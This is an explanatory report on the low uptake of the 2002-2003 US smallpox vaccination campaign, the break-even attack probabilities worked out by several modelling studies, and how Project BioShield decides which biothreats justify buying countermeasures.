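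The Institute of Medicine put most of the blame on the government's failure to explain its reasons. Bush and his officials said repeatedly that they knew of no imminent attack, yet they wanted the vaccinations done in a month. They never told health workers why smallpox had become urgent, or why they had chosen to vaccinate 500,000 people and then 10 million. The president of one large hospital system told the committee that he lacked the evidence to justify vaccinating even a core group of 100 staff. He wondered whether officials knew of a weaponised virus and were keeping quiet about it.

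Another health system decided not to vaccinate staff until a smallpox case appeared anywhere in the world, the government issued a specific warning, or virus stocks were found outside the two official laboratories. This was sensible given what its managers knew, because the vaccine still works if given within a few days of exposure, and waiting would spare patients and staff its risks in the meantime. But the first cases might not be recognised in time, and hospitals would have to vaccinate their own staff in the middle of an emergency.

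Hundreds of hospitals opted out of the programme. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, estimated that about a third would. The hospitals worried about infecting patients with weak immune systems, losing staff to sick leave, and facing lawsuits. By June 2003, only 40% of acute-care hospitals had even one vaccinated employee and only a tenth had two or more, whereas Modlin's calculation had assumed about 100 at each. Some newspapers called those who were reluctant "refuseniks" and "vaccine-dodgers", and doctors reported being called unpatriotic. The programme was supposed to be voluntary, and this pressure did not give people a good reason to take part.

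Volunteers also had to consider who would pay if the vaccine made them ill. The Homeland Security Act protected manufacturers, vaccinators and the institutions that ran clinics against lawsuits from the day the programme began, but it offered no compensation to health workers injured by the vaccine. Officials expected workers' compensation and ordinary health insurance to cover such cases, but coverage varied by state and often paid only part of a salary. Hospitals that ran no clinics also feared being liable if an employee vaccinated elsewhere infected a patient.

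Senators asked for a compensation plan on 23 January, the day before vaccination began. The administration proposed one on 6 March, and Bush signed the Smallpox Emergency Personnel Protection Act on 30 April, when only a few hundred people a week were still coming forward. The list of qualifying injuries followed in late August and the administrative rules in December. In July, Senators Ted Kennedy and Chris Dodd complained that the delay was driving away emergency workers (*Smallpox: More fear of vaccine than of attack* (2003)). Numbers did not recover after the law passed, which suggests that compensation alone could not have revived the programme by then. We cannot tell from this whether the law would have made a difference in January, when people were deciding whether to be vaccinated.

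Supporters of vaccination quoted in *Why Has the Smallpox Program Stalled Out?* (2004) argued instead that officials had failed to distinguish the small risk to healthy, well-screened adults from the much larger risk to children and the sick. They also thought the government relied too much on experience with natural outbreaks, which might be a poor guide to a deliberate release in a mobile population with little immunity. Apart from heart inflammation, the military results support their view that the risk to healthy, well-screened adults was small. But a volunteer who accepted this would still have wanted to know the benefit. Julie Gerberding, the CDC's director, told the Senate in July 2003 that low uptake was generally attributed both to a belief that an attack was unlikely and to fear of the vaccine.

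Israel's experience suggests that the failure was not limited to the United States. Its programme for health workers began in August 2002, and by the following March about 18,000 of 150,000 had been vaccinated. A health ministry spokesman called the turnout "a big disappointment" and partly blamed the timing, saying the campaign had started just before the national holidays and never regained momentum. Four people went to hospital, though the ministry considered three of them fine. The fourth was taking steroids, which had weakened her immune system, so her husband, a health worker, should have been screened out of vaccination. She developed generalized vaccinia after he was vaccinated, but recovered with treatment.

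The Israelis used a vaccine that Strom described as milder, but it may also have been less likely to work. In *Clinical and immune responses after revaccination of Israeli adults*, Grotto, Klement and colleagues found only minor side effects among 159 previously vaccinated people, but vaccination succeeded in just 61% of them, compared with 96% of previously vaccinated people in the American military's pilot. The comparison is loose because the vaccines and techniques differed, but it does show that waiting for a gentler vaccine, as Thompson had preferred, would not necessarily have removed the trade-off.

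### What local health departments gave up

The campaign initially had no funding of its own. In November 2002, the CDC told states to pay for it from bioterrorism grants they had already received and mostly committed to other work. By March 2003, on average only 7% of this money was still uncommitted. Gerberding put the basic cost of giving the vaccine at $13 a person. Surveys by the associations of state and local health officials, which also counted planning, training and follow-up, found costs of $79 to $1,784 a person, averaging $265 for state agencies and $204 for local ones.

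At those averages, the whole campaign cost roughly $8 million to $10 million, a tiny part of the biodefense budget. Congress provided $100 million for it in April. One local official later testified that the money came too late for her agency, which had already cut other commitments.

Staff time was the scarcer resource. In a March 2003 survey of local health agencies, 79% reported that smallpox work was harming their other preparations for bioterrorism, and 53% said that smallpox and other bioterrorism work had taken resources from services such as childhood immunisation (GAO). The Institute of Medicine lists cancelled family planning clinics and cuts in tobacco control. One county had to fight a tuberculosis outbreak while the smallpox campaign was taking up its staff's time.

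These figures warrant caution because the survey came from the local agencies' own association, which was asking the federal government for more money at the time. Many states also had severe budget problems unrelated to smallpox, and nobody measured how many children missed their vaccinations or how many infections followed. Still, the agencies had little reason to invent a conflict with their other bioterrorism work, which the federal government was also funding. The more serious harm may have been to preparedness itself, because departments put aside broader plans to meet a target for one disease.

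### The Institute of Medicine's review

The Institute of Medicine's committee had advised the CDC throughout the campaign, at the agency's request, but the committee's 2005 review was severe. Its most important finding was that someone had stopped the CDC from speaking freely as the country's scientific authority on public health. The committee thought the restrictions had "presumably" come from the top of the executive branch. This was an inference, because the committee had no access to the White House discussions and relied heavily on press reports, public testimony and its own meetings. It could not say whether the CDC was forbidden to share intelligence about smallpox or had never seen it. State health officials were still asking for the reasoning behind the campaign in May 2003 and, as far as the committee knew, never received it.

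The committee accepted that some intelligence must stay secret, but it wanted the government to say openly when secrecy was preventing the CDC from doing its job, so that doctors would know they were being asked to act on trust. This modest step would have addressed the suspicion of the hospital president who thought he was missing something, though it might not have persuaded him to vaccinate his staff.

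The review also criticised the government for never revisiting its original assumptions. American inspectors reported in September 2003 that they had found no weapons of mass destruction and no evidence of smallpox in Iraq. The administration did not withdraw or repeat its assessment of the threat. The committee asked how the decision to vaccinate could stay the same if the evidence for it had changed.

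In May 2003, the committee called for a pause to study safety before the programme expanded, and in June ACIP advised against expansion. Both were good opportunities to reconsider, but Gerberding responded by restating the CDC's commitment to continuing. The programme had no scheduled points for formal evaluation, although GAO had recommended them a generation earlier for any programme based on very limited scientific data. GAO gave that advice after the 1976 swine flu campaign, which vaccinated Americans against an epidemic that never arrived.

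By April 2003, the CDC was suggesting that 50,000 vaccinated workers might be enough, a tenth of the original target, and GAO could not find out how the CDC had arrived at that number. In November, Gerberding said that the CDC had never had a vaccination programme, only a preparedness programme, although its official name was the National Smallpox Vaccination Program.

There was a good argument for the change of emphasis. Vaccinated staff are useful only if someone has planned where they will go and what they will do, and a hospital can train people to recognise smallpox without vaccinating any of them. But the CDC had no agreed way of measuring preparedness. It drafted 127 indicators and later cut them to a few dozen, none of which was in use when the committee finished its work. The federal goal was for each state to be able to vaccinate its whole population within ten days of an attack.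 The committee pointed out that the vaccine is thought to protect people only if they receive it within three or four days of exposure, so ten days would probably be too slow if many people had been exposed at once.

### What the campaign left behind

Gerberding told the Senate that every state now had a detailed smallpox response plan and a local supply of vaccine, and that training sessions had reached 1.8 million health workers. These were real changes, but they measure effort better than readiness. The committee found no evidence that the country could carry out the plans.

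The campaign's preparations were partially tested in May and June 2003, when monkeypox, a disease related to smallpox, appeared in the Midwest. People had caught it from pet prairie dogs infected by imported African rodents. Health departments reported 71 confirmed or possible cases in six states. Thanks to the campaign, doctors knew more about such rashes, the affected states had smallpox vaccine available, and trained staff gave it to 30 people to protect them from monkeypox. But 13 days passed before anyone told the CDC about the outbreak. A delay that long could have been disastrous with smallpox, which spreads much more easily between people.

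Health officials also reported that the new contacts between hospitals and public health departments had helped them deal with SARS, a dangerous respiratory disease that spread from China that winter. The committee found little hard evidence for this but thought it plausible. There is stronger evidence that smallpox vaccine can inflame the heart, a discovery that changed how doctors screened people for the vaccine from then on.

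D. A. Henderson, an adviser to the health secretary, had told the *New York Times* in July 2002 that the government could easily vaccinate half a million people. Two years later, he said there was no longer any need to vaccinate emergency workers in advance. By then the country had bought enough vaccine for everyone, and many cities had become better at responding to an attack.

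## How likely must an attack be for vaccination in advance to save lives?

Vaccinating against smallpox before an attack kills a few people whether or not the attack comes, and saves lives only if it does. Vaccination should therefore save more people than it kills only if the chance of an attack is above some break-even probability. Researchers calculated this probability in 2002 and 2003, and their results ranged from less than one in ten thousand to a finding that vaccination would kill more people than it saved even if an attack were certain. The results depended heavily on how large an attack the researchers assumed and how well they expected the country to respond.

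### The formula

Suppose that vaccination kills L people if no attack comes, and that it saves S lives, after subtracting its own victims, if one does. If the chance of an attack is P, the expected gain is P × S and the expected loss is (1 − P) × L. The gain is larger when

P > L / (L + S)

L + S is the number of attack deaths that vaccination prevents, so the break-even probability is vaccine deaths divided by L + S. P has to be the probability of an attack at any time during the period of protection, which Bicknell and Bloem (2003) put at about ten years in *Smallpox and Bioterrorism*. Bicknell, a former Massachusetts health commissioner, and Bloem, a former hospital chief executive, supported the president's plan.

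The best-known estimate comes from *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette, Boer and colleagues, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND that appeared online in December 2002, the month President Bush announced his plan. It assumed that about 90% of the country's 10 million health workers would accept the vaccine. At roughly 2.75 deaths per million, vaccinating 9.1 million people would kill 25, so L is 25.

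That death rate is above the historical figure of one or two per million, probably because the team allowed for more people with weakened immune systems. It also includes deaths among people who catch the vaccine virus from someone else. In an interview in Relias Media's *RAND study*, Samuel Bozzette said that such transmission had once caused half of all complications.

For an attack on a building, the team expected 300 deaths if hospitals isolated the patients and health officials vaccinated their contacts. If health workers had also been vaccinated in advance, it expected 213 deaths, including the 25 vaccine deaths. S is therefore 87, and the break-even probability is 25 / (25 + 87), or 22% over ten years, which is about 2.5% a year.

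### How the size of the attack changes the answer

Bozzette and colleagues modelled five kinds of attack. The table's figures for net lives saved in the two airport attacks are derived from the break-even probabilities. The last column is a lower limit, calculated as if vaccinating health workers and the public could prevent every death from an attack.

| Scenario | Deaths without prior vaccination | Net lives saved by vaccinating health workers | Break-even, health workers | Break-even, health workers and public |
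|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release from a laboratory | 7 | none | never | never |
| Infected people spreading the virus | 19 | none | never | never |
| Building | 300 | 87 | 0.22 | never |
| Airport, low impact | 2,735 | about 475 | 0.05 | at least 0.18 |
| Airport, high impact | 54,729 | about 12,500 | 0.002 | at least 0.009 |

The threshold for health workers varies a hundredfold between the building attack and the worst airport attack. In the two smallest scenarios there is no threshold, because the vaccine would kill more people than the attack. To settle the policy, officials therefore needed a probability for each size of attack, rather than a single probability of any smallpox attack.

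A hypothetical example shows how much the largest attack matters. Suppose the chances are 5% for a building attack, 1% for a low-impact airport attack and 0.1% for a high-impact one. Vaccinating health workers would then prevent about 23 attack deaths on average, compared with the 25 deaths it would cause. More than half of the prevented deaths would come from the high-impact attack, and if its probability were 0.2% instead, vaccination would prevent more deaths than it causes. But nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% chance for an event that has never happened.

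The case for vaccinating the public is much weaker. Vaccinating 60% of Americans, including health workers, would kill about 482 people, more than the building attack. Bozzette and colleagues favoured vaccinating the public only if a national attack or several simultaneous attacks were highly likely. A mass campaign would vaccinate a huge number of people who would never have encountered the virus, whereas health workers are far more likely to come into contact with the first patients. Health workers made up 19% of those infected in the airport attacks and 57% in the laboratory release.

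### How the response changes the answer

Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, thought that the RAND team had taken a successful response for granted. Kaplan (2026), in *Vaccination Policy in the Large and in the Small(pox!)*, a set of lecture slides on work from the time of the campaign, reduces the RAND model to an approximate formula:

deaths ≈ people first infected × share not vaccinated × (1 + R before) / (1 − R after) × chance of dying

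R is the average number of people each patient infects, before and after health officials start to control the outbreak. Bozzette and colleagues set the value after control begins at 0.1, however many people the attack had infected and however few staff were available. Kaplan warns that "It is dangerous to evaluate a policy by assuming it works." With R at 0.1, even a perfect response could reduce deaths by only 10%, so the team unsurprisingly found little extra benefit in immediately vaccinating the public in an attacked region. If each patient infected 0.5 others instead, deaths would rise by 80%. The threshold for the building attack would then fall from 22% to about 12%, provided that prior vaccination still prevented the same share of deaths.

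Kaplan's team had modelled two responses to an attack on a city of 10 million people. In traced vaccination, staff find and vaccinate the contacts of each patient. They cannot start until new patients appear, and they have to reach the contacts within the few days when the vaccine still works. In mass vaccination, staff vaccinate the whole city at once. At one death per million people vaccinated, vaccinating everyone before an attack would kill ten people, so the break-even probability of an attack is ten divided by the number of deaths expected after one.

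| Response after the attack | Deaths implied | Break-even for the city | Break-even if the whole country is vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced vaccination only | about 110,000 | 0.009% | about 0.25% |
| Traced, then mass vaccination if tracing fails | about 5,000 | 0.2% | about 6% |
| Immediate mass vaccination | about 560 | 1.8% | about 50% |

We calculated the last column from Kaplan's figures, assuming the attack stays in one city. Vaccinating a country of 280 million would cause 28 times as many vaccine deaths as vaccinating that city alone, for the same benefit. This column is more relevant to a national campaign because nobody knew which city terrorists would choose.

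Kaplan deliberately assumed the worst about how the disease spreads, with everyone in the city equally likely to meet everyone else. A team led by Betz Halloran instead modelled a community of 2,000 people with households, schools and neighbourhoods, and found only about twice as many deaths under traced vaccination as under mass vaccination. Kaplan's ratio was about 200. He answered that traced vaccination does worse relative to mass vaccination as the population grows, and that his model gave roughly similar results to Halloran's when he used the smaller community's numbers. This is a good reply to the claim that random mixing explains the whole difference, but we can't tell from a community of 2,000 whether his figures for a large city are right.

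On either model, a country that can vaccinate quickly after an attack has less reason to vaccinate beforehand. Kaplan wanted governments to plan for a large attack even if a small one was more likely, because mass vaccination would cause few extra deaths after a small attack, while relying on tracing after a large one could be disastrous. That argument is much stronger for mass vaccination after an attack than before one, because vaccinating in advance causes deaths even if no attack comes. By late 2002, the United States had enough vaccine for everyone if it was diluted, which made waiting more attractive, provided the states could meet the goal of vaccinating their populations within ten days.

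### One person's choice

Health workers deciding whether to volunteer had a different question to answer, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Martin Meltzer of the CDC compared each person's risks before and after vaccination. In Meltzer (2003), in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, a self-interested person accepts the vaccine if

chance of attack × chance of exposure × chance of infection × vaccine effectiveness > chance of serious harm from the vaccine

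Meltzer counted death and two severe complications as serious harm and put their combined risk from vaccination at 1 in 100,000. If a health worker has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting a smallpox patient and a 70% chance of then catching the disease, and the vaccine is 98% effective, the break-even probability of an attack is about 1 in 700, which Meltzer rounds to 1 in 1,000. The last column repeats the calculation with a risk of 1 in 10,000, Meltzer's figure for probable heart inflammation in the civilian campaign.

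| Person | Chance of exposure in an attack causing 1,000 cases before detection | Break-even chance of attack | With heart inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any US resident | 1 in 280,000 | never | never |
| Resident of a targeted area of 9 million | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 11 | 9 in 10 |
| Health worker, low exposure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 7 |
| Health worker, high exposure | 1 in 100 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 70 |
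| Outbreak investigator | 1 in 2.5 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,600 |

These figures treat a case of smallpox and a serious vaccine reaction as equally bad. That is hard to defend, especially for heart inflammation, since most patients recover from it. Meltzer also tried counting one case of smallpox as equal to 35 serious reactions. This divides every threshold by 35, so the health worker with high exposure would accept vaccination if the chance of an attack were at least about 1 in 24,000. People vaccinated in childhood had roughly a tenth of the usual risk of the older complications, so their thresholds are also about a tenth as high.

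Even so, refusing was reasonable for most hospital staff. Meltzer imagined an attack that infected 1,000 people in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where about 65,000 people worked in hospital emergency rooms. In the first week or so, about 100 patients might go to those hospitals. An emergency worker's chance of meeting one would be about 1 in 650, which gives a break-even probability of about 1 in 100. If each patient infected ten staff, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 1,500. Both figures are for an attack on the worker's own region, so the probability of an attack somewhere in the country would have to be higher. Staff who rarely saw new patients had even less reason to volunteer.

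People who waited could usually still be vaccinated after exposure. Meltzer cites one study of families in which about 2% of contacts vaccinated within a week of exposure developed smallpox, compared with 79% of those never vaccinated. In another study, with delays of up to ten days, the figures were 75% and 96%. Kaplan doubted that the data on vaccination after exposure were reliable. If he was right, waiting was riskier than it looked, particularly for an emergency nurse who might treat a patient before anyone suspected smallpox.

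Outbreak investigators had the strongest case for volunteering, because they would seek out infected people. A small programme for them made sense even if an attack was far too unlikely to justify vaccinating 10 million people. This supports the initial position of the government's expert panel, which was to vaccinate only designated responders.

### Self-interest and the group

Meltzer's calculation leaves out the protection that vaccinated people give others by not spreading the disease. *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy* (Bauch, Galvani and Earn, 2003) combines an epidemic model with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the model, each person either accepts the vaccine now or waits and seeks it after an attack. As more people accept it, those who wait become less likely to be infected, so others have less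 reason to volunteer.

Voluntary uptake settles at the point where vaccination and waiting are equally risky. The team assumed a 1% chance of an attack, a one-in-a-million chance of dying from the vaccine and a 30% chance of dying from smallpox once infected. The risks are then equal when people who wait have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of infection if there is an attack, since 0.01 × 1/3,000 × 0.3 is one in a million. Voluntary uptake would reach that point at 19% of the population, but 47% would have to be vaccinated to minimise total deaths. The voluntary policy would lead to 54% more expected deaths than vaccinating 47%.

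Those percentages depend on the inputs. When Bauch and colleagues varied them across 100,000 runs, voluntary uptake averaged 48%, while the level best for the group averaged 65%. Voluntary uptake never exceeded the group's best level, and expected deaths were on average 22% higher under the voluntary policy than at that level. Counting non-fatal vaccine injuries as well lowered the two uptake averages to 17% and 36%.

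Polls at the time found that about 60% of Americans would accept the vaccine. In the team's main model, purely self-interested people would accept it at that rate only if the chance of an attack was 4.7%. People may have thought an attack more likely than the researchers did, wanted to protect their families, or found it easy to say yes to a pollster.

The model does not show that health workers were selfish to refuse. If an attack is unlikely enough, the voluntary vaccination rate and the best rate for the group are both zero, so nobody is free-riding. The model also describes the general public, whereas vaccinated hospital staff would have protected their patients and kept emergency departments open. Bozzette conceded that individual workers would probably not benefit, because their town would probably have no outbreak, but thought vaccination was "the right thing to do" for national security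 (Relias Media). He was in effect asking workers to make a sacrifice, and they could judge whether it was worthwhile only if they knew roughly how likely an attack was.

### Vaccine deaths, deterrence and delay

The number of vaccine deaths was also uncertain. Bicknell and Bloem argued that careful screening would make the vaccine far safer than the official figures implied. They estimated from old surveys that about 45 million vaccinations of people aged 15 and over had caused only three deaths among those without underlying disease, or one in 15 million. If their estimate of deaths among people infected by accident is included, vaccinating 9.1 million health workers would kill one or two people instead of 25. The threshold for the building attack would then fall from 22% to about 1.3%.

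The rate is imprecise because it rests on only three deaths and on estimates of how many people were vaccinated in most of the years studied. It may also be too low, since the military vaccine may have triggered the reservist's death, and one death among half a million people is about two per million.

The heart attacks of March 2003 suggested that the vaccine might be more dangerous than researchers had thought. They had not expected cardiac deaths, because two studies of death certificates from the 1950s and 1960s had found none, according to National Academies Press' *Smallpox and Smallpox Control in the Historical Context*. If the vaccine had caused the two fatal heart attacks among 37,901 civilian volunteers, vaccinating 9.1 million people would have killed about 480. Vaccinating health workers would then have killed more people than it saved even if a building attack were certain, and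 the worst airport attack would have had to be nearly 4% likely, rather than 0.2%, for vaccination to save lives overall. Later evidence suggests that the deaths were a coincidence, but officials could not know that in March. Given how many people the vaccine might have killed, it made sense to stop and check.

All these thresholds leave out deterrence, a possible benefit of vaccination. Bozzette expected vaccination to have a "strong deterrent effect", and Kaplan warned that hospitals which publicly opted out might invite an attack. Dale Rose reconstructed the decision from interviews and committee minutes, and several officials told him that deterrence was central to the White House's case (Rose (2006), in *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?*). If vaccinating health workers halved the chance of a building attack, the break-even probability would fall from 22% to 12%.

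No one offered evidence for an effect of that size. Almost all Americans would still have been susceptible after the first two phases, and a terrorist could have switched to a different weapon. A large stockpile and a fast response might also deter attackers, without injuring anyone.

Slow recognition of an outbreak would strengthen the case for vaccinating in advance, because more people would meet infectious patients before anyone took precautions. Meltzer's figures assume 1,000 cases before detection and an effective response afterwards. With 100,000 cases, a member of the public who considered smallpox 35 times worse than a serious vaccine reaction would accept vaccination once the chance of an attack reached about 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10. *Smallpox outbreak scenarios and reactive intervention protocols*, a recent modeling study for South Korea, also found that early recognition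 and rapid intervention were the key factors, and that mass vaccination was essential when recognition came late. Training doctors to identify smallpox therefore reduces the need to vaccinate in advance.

### The probability nobody supplied

The government never gave its vaccine panel a figure to compare with any of these thresholds. According to minutes quoted by Rose, members asked at the panel's June 2002 meeting whether they should decide at all without data on the risk of disease. They were told that the risk was "not zero but is perceived to be low", and that a secret briefing would probably not change their decision.

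The phrase "low, but not zero" fits every break-even probability in the RAND study. On the RAND figures, someone who takes it to mean 1 in 10,000 should oppose vaccinating even health workers, while someone who takes it to mean 1 in 100 and fears a large airport attack should favour vaccinating them. Bozzette said that critics mostly accepted his model but disputed the conclusions. Health professionals thought the president's plan was too aggressive, and defence analysts thought it was too timid. The two groups may well have had different probabilities in mind, but neither had to state one.

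Rose argues that preparedness had a different logic from public health, because its advocates thought the likelihood of an attack was unknowable and so looked for weaknesses in the country's defences. This fairly describes how officials reasoned. The approach works well enough for buying vaccine or writing plans, which harm almost nobody, but it is a poor basis for giving people a vaccine that will kill some of them, because any decision to go ahead implies that the chance of an attack is above the break-even point. Officials could at least have published the break-even points and said whether they thought the chance of an attack was above or below them.

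One CDC official told Rose that public health leaders would have recommended vaccinating everyone if a release had been even 10% likely. On the RAND figures, vaccinating everyone at that probability would have saved lives overall if the threat was a high-impact airport attack, but would have killed more people than it saved if the threat was any of the smaller attacks.

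## How does the US government decide which threats justify buying a drug or vaccine?

The experts who advised on smallpox vaccination in 2002 never received an estimate of how likely an attack was. Two years later, Congress gave Project BioShield a formal procedure for deciding which threats justify buying medical countermeasures, which does not require such an estimate either. Its central step is the material threat determination, a finding by the Secretary of Homeland Security that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent threatens the US population enough to affect national security. The finding is based on how many people a plausible attack could harm. The government has used likelihood mainly to choose which agents to examine and which purchases to put first. In 2008, the National Research Council found serious faults in the government's method of estimating likelihood.

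### From a threat to a purchase

The table follows the U.S. Code as Congress last amended this part of it, in December 2022.

| Step | Who decides | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the threat from an agent | Department of Homeland Security | Very little, because the assessments are classified |
| Determine that it is a material threat | Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting the health secretary | The names of the agents |
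| Assess the effects on public health and decide whether countermeasures are necessary | Health secretary | Congress receives notice of the finding |
| Judge which products exist and would be suitable | Health secretary, consulting DHS | The results, minus anything that would reveal weaknesses in public health |
| Call for a new product if none is suitable (optional) | President, on a joint proposal from both secretaries | Companies receive the specifications and a commitment to buy |
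| Choose products to buy with BioShield money | Health secretary, consulting DHS | Congress receives notice, including why other suppliers lost |
| Sign the contract and take delivery | BARDA, the health department's countermeasures office | The contracts, but not storage sites or sensitive details of the stockpile |

DHS first assesses the threat. It must use all the relevant intelligence it is entitled to see, however highly classified, and it consults 30 to 40 specialists for each assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2007). GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) describes the next steps. Intelligence officials outline plausible attacks that terrorists might choose to cause as many casualties as possible, and analysts estimate how many people would be exposed and to what dose. The health department uses those figures to estimate how many people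 would fall ill, go to hospital or die, and how soon treatment would have to begin.

A committee of agencies then recommends what to buy and how much. Its members come from the main federal health agencies and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Agriculture (Ravi and Adalja, 2017, *Strengthening the US Medical Countermeasure Enterprise for Biological Threats*). Before buying, the health secretary must consider how much the stockpile needs, whether companies can deliver that amount within ten years, and whether the product lacks a significant commercial market.

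At first the president also had to approve every purchase, a task Bush delegated to his budget director. The law now requires presidential approval only for a call to develop a new product. The change made buying simpler, but it removed a required review of each purchase by an official outside the two departments.

The early steps were less orderly than they appear in the table. DHS had no written procedure for its threat assessments, and GAO found that DHS had consulted other agencies in at least four different ways on the first 17. For one assessment, DHS did not discuss the plan with the health department beforehand or hold a workshop. Health officials, who had to turn the results into orders for medicine, declined to sign a draft agreement with DHS in 2008, partly because they wanted more say over the assumptions and data.

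### The list

| Date of determination | Agents or diseases |
|---|---|
| About 2004 | Anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, radiological and nuclear agents |
| September 2006 | Multidrug-resistant anthrax, plague, tularemia, typhus, glanders, melioidosis, and the Ebola, Marburg and Junin viruses |
| Between June 2011 and January 2014 | Cyanides, volatile nerve agents |

By 2011, DHS had assessed 17 agents and found that three were not material threats, so an assessment did not automatically put an agent on the list. But DHS did not add or remove any biological agents between 2006 and 2014, based on a comparison of the 2007 and 2011 reports with a June 2014 list in the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. The health department had predicted in 2007 that DHS would issue no more determinations unless technology advanced or officials came to understand the threats differently.

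Critics at the time thought the list was growing too slowly, and members of Congress introduced bills that would have made DHS assess every significant known agent by the end of 2007. The Congressional Research Service doubted that a longer list would speed up purchases, because the health department had not yet bought any drugs or vaccines against many of the agents already on it. A determination allows the government to spend BioShield money on countermeasures against an agent, but it does not rank the agent against others or oblige anyone to buy.

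The purchases have covered far fewer threats than the list. Of the $3.3 billion that the health department committed from BioShield's original ten-year fund, about 90% was for anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin, all from the first group. The department spent none of the money on plague, tularemia or Ebola. The Congressional Research Service notes that there can be good reasons for such gaps, for example if a commercial drug already works or a new one would take too much time and money.

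### Anthrax, from scenario to doses

Anthrax was among the first agents on the list. In November 2004, the health department ordered 75 million doses of a new vaccine. It expected each person to need three doses, so the order would have covered 25 million people, or about one American in twelve. The department planned to give the vaccine after an attack, to people who had been exposed but were not yet ill.

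The reasoning behind the 25 million figure is not public, although the arithmetic is. The threat assessment is classified, and the Congressional Research Service reports the number of doses but not the scenario it was based on. In 2004, the White House was coordinating the work on consequences and requirements. The health department took over in 2006 and by 2011 had produced four studies of anthrax, which also covered the cost and effectiveness of countermeasures and different ways of using the vaccine.

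Such studies account for the amount released, the weather, the population, and how long officials need to detect the attack and hand out medicine. The number of doses needed depends just as much on how officials plan to use a product. After a release of spores, nobody would know exactly who had inhaled them, so vaccinating everyone who might have been exposed would require far more doses than treating the sick. The department's first two contracts for anthrax treatments were for only 30,000 doses in total.

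GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) found that the health department had not explained clearly to everyone involved how it meant to use the new vaccine, and that its plans changed over time. This confusion contributed to the contract's failure. It also means that the figure of 75 million was less firmly based than the formal process behind it suggests.

### What role probability plays

In its comments on GAO's 2011 report, the health department objected to the word "risk" for threat assessments because they do not estimate the probability that anyone will use a particular agent. GAO accepted the point but kept the word. The legal test for a material threat does not mention probability either.

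The scenarios must be plausible, which excludes attacks that intelligence officials think nobody could attempt. But an attack with a 1 in 10 chance and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance may both be plausible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized such assessments for traditionally concentrating on unlikely worst cases and paying little attention to what was known about actual adversaries. GAO's description partly supports this criticism, because although intelligence officials help choose the scenarios, they start from what would cause the most casualties.

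Suppose a vaccine costs $878 million, the price of the 2004 anthrax order, and would save 10,000 lives in an attack. If there is a 10% chance of an attack while the vaccine is usable, the government pays about $878,000 for each life it can expect to save. If the chance is 0.1%, it pays about $88 million. The threat assessment would be the same in both cases, even though the cost per life saved differs a hundredfold. Unlike a mistaken vaccination campaign, a mistaken purchase injures nobody, but it takes money from other health programmes.

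A determination formally rests on consequences alone, but estimates of likelihood probably affected which agents DHS considered in 2006. A presidential directive of April 2004 required DHS to rank biological threats by risk, which combines the chance of an attack with its consequences. The Congressional Research Service reports that DHS completed the first ranking in 2006 and used it to help decide which agents should have threat assessments and determinations. DHS issued nine determinations in September of that year. A second directive, in January 2007, called for a single ranking of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats to set priorities for research and purchases.

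### The dispute over predicting terrorists

The 2006 ranking covered 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, which divides an attack into branching stages, starting with how often a group would begin one. Experts estimated the probability of each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of one complete attack, and multiplying that chance by the expected harm gives the attack's contribution to the risk.

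DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method. The reviewers considered bioterrorism a grave threat that could cause millions of casualties, but in their 2008 report they advised against using the ranking for any decision until DHS had corrected it. Their main objection was that the model treated terrorists' choices like the weather, even though terrorists can see which defences a country has prepared and choose a different weapon. The reviewers therefore said the probability of each choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

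When attackers can change their plans, a model that assumes fixed probabilities for each agent will tend to overstate the value of a defence against a single agent and understate the value of defences that work against many. Suppose experts think that, if terrorists attack, there is a 60% chance they will use agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 40% chance they will use agent B, which would kill 800. The expected toll is 920 deaths. A new drug would cut deaths from A to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 380, and the drug appears to save 540 lives. If the terrorists learn about the drug and switch to B, the toll is 800, and the drug saves only 120.

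The reviewers suggested several replacements. In one, the government invests in defences, terrorists respond to the defences they see, and the government then responds to the attack with what it has bought. The reviewers also found mathematical errors, including in the calculation of how many attacks to expect, and thought the model of how disease spreads was more detailed than the data could support. DHS had published only relative risks, without the figures needed to convert them into actual probabilities and casualties, so officials could not tell whether an attack with even a highly ranked agent was at all likely.

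DHS (2008) promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions. With that short statement it published a 23-page rebuttal, 287 pages of supporting material and a letter from a senior official listing technical concerns about the review. According to the rebuttal, the reviewers' interim report had already asked for a better analysis of the "intelligent adversary" (DHS). The supporting material includes a letter to the National Academies that singles out the same recommendation (DHS). DHS had agreed with the interim report's advice and planned to act on it, but the reviewers had seen no progress when they finished deliberating in May 2007.

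The reviewers were right that fixed probabilities are a poor way to judge a visible defence. But their alternative still takes a lot of judgment, because someone must decide what the terrorists want, what they know and what they can make. Modelling terrorists as careful planners could also be misleading, since a group may choose a weapon because one of its members knows how to work with it, not because it has compared every option.

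### What came after the 2006 ranking

DHS kept using the approach. It issued new biological rankings in 2008 and 2010, and combined rankings for all types of weapon in 2008 and 2011. By then its software was running millions of hypothetical attacks. According to GAO, DHS estimated the likelihood of an attack from how vulnerable American cities were and what an adversary would probably do, which it judged partly from intelligence. That description is consistent with a model in which terrorists adapt, but it does not establish that DHS had rebuilt the model as the reviewers wanted. DHS also decided to update the rankings every four years instead of every two.

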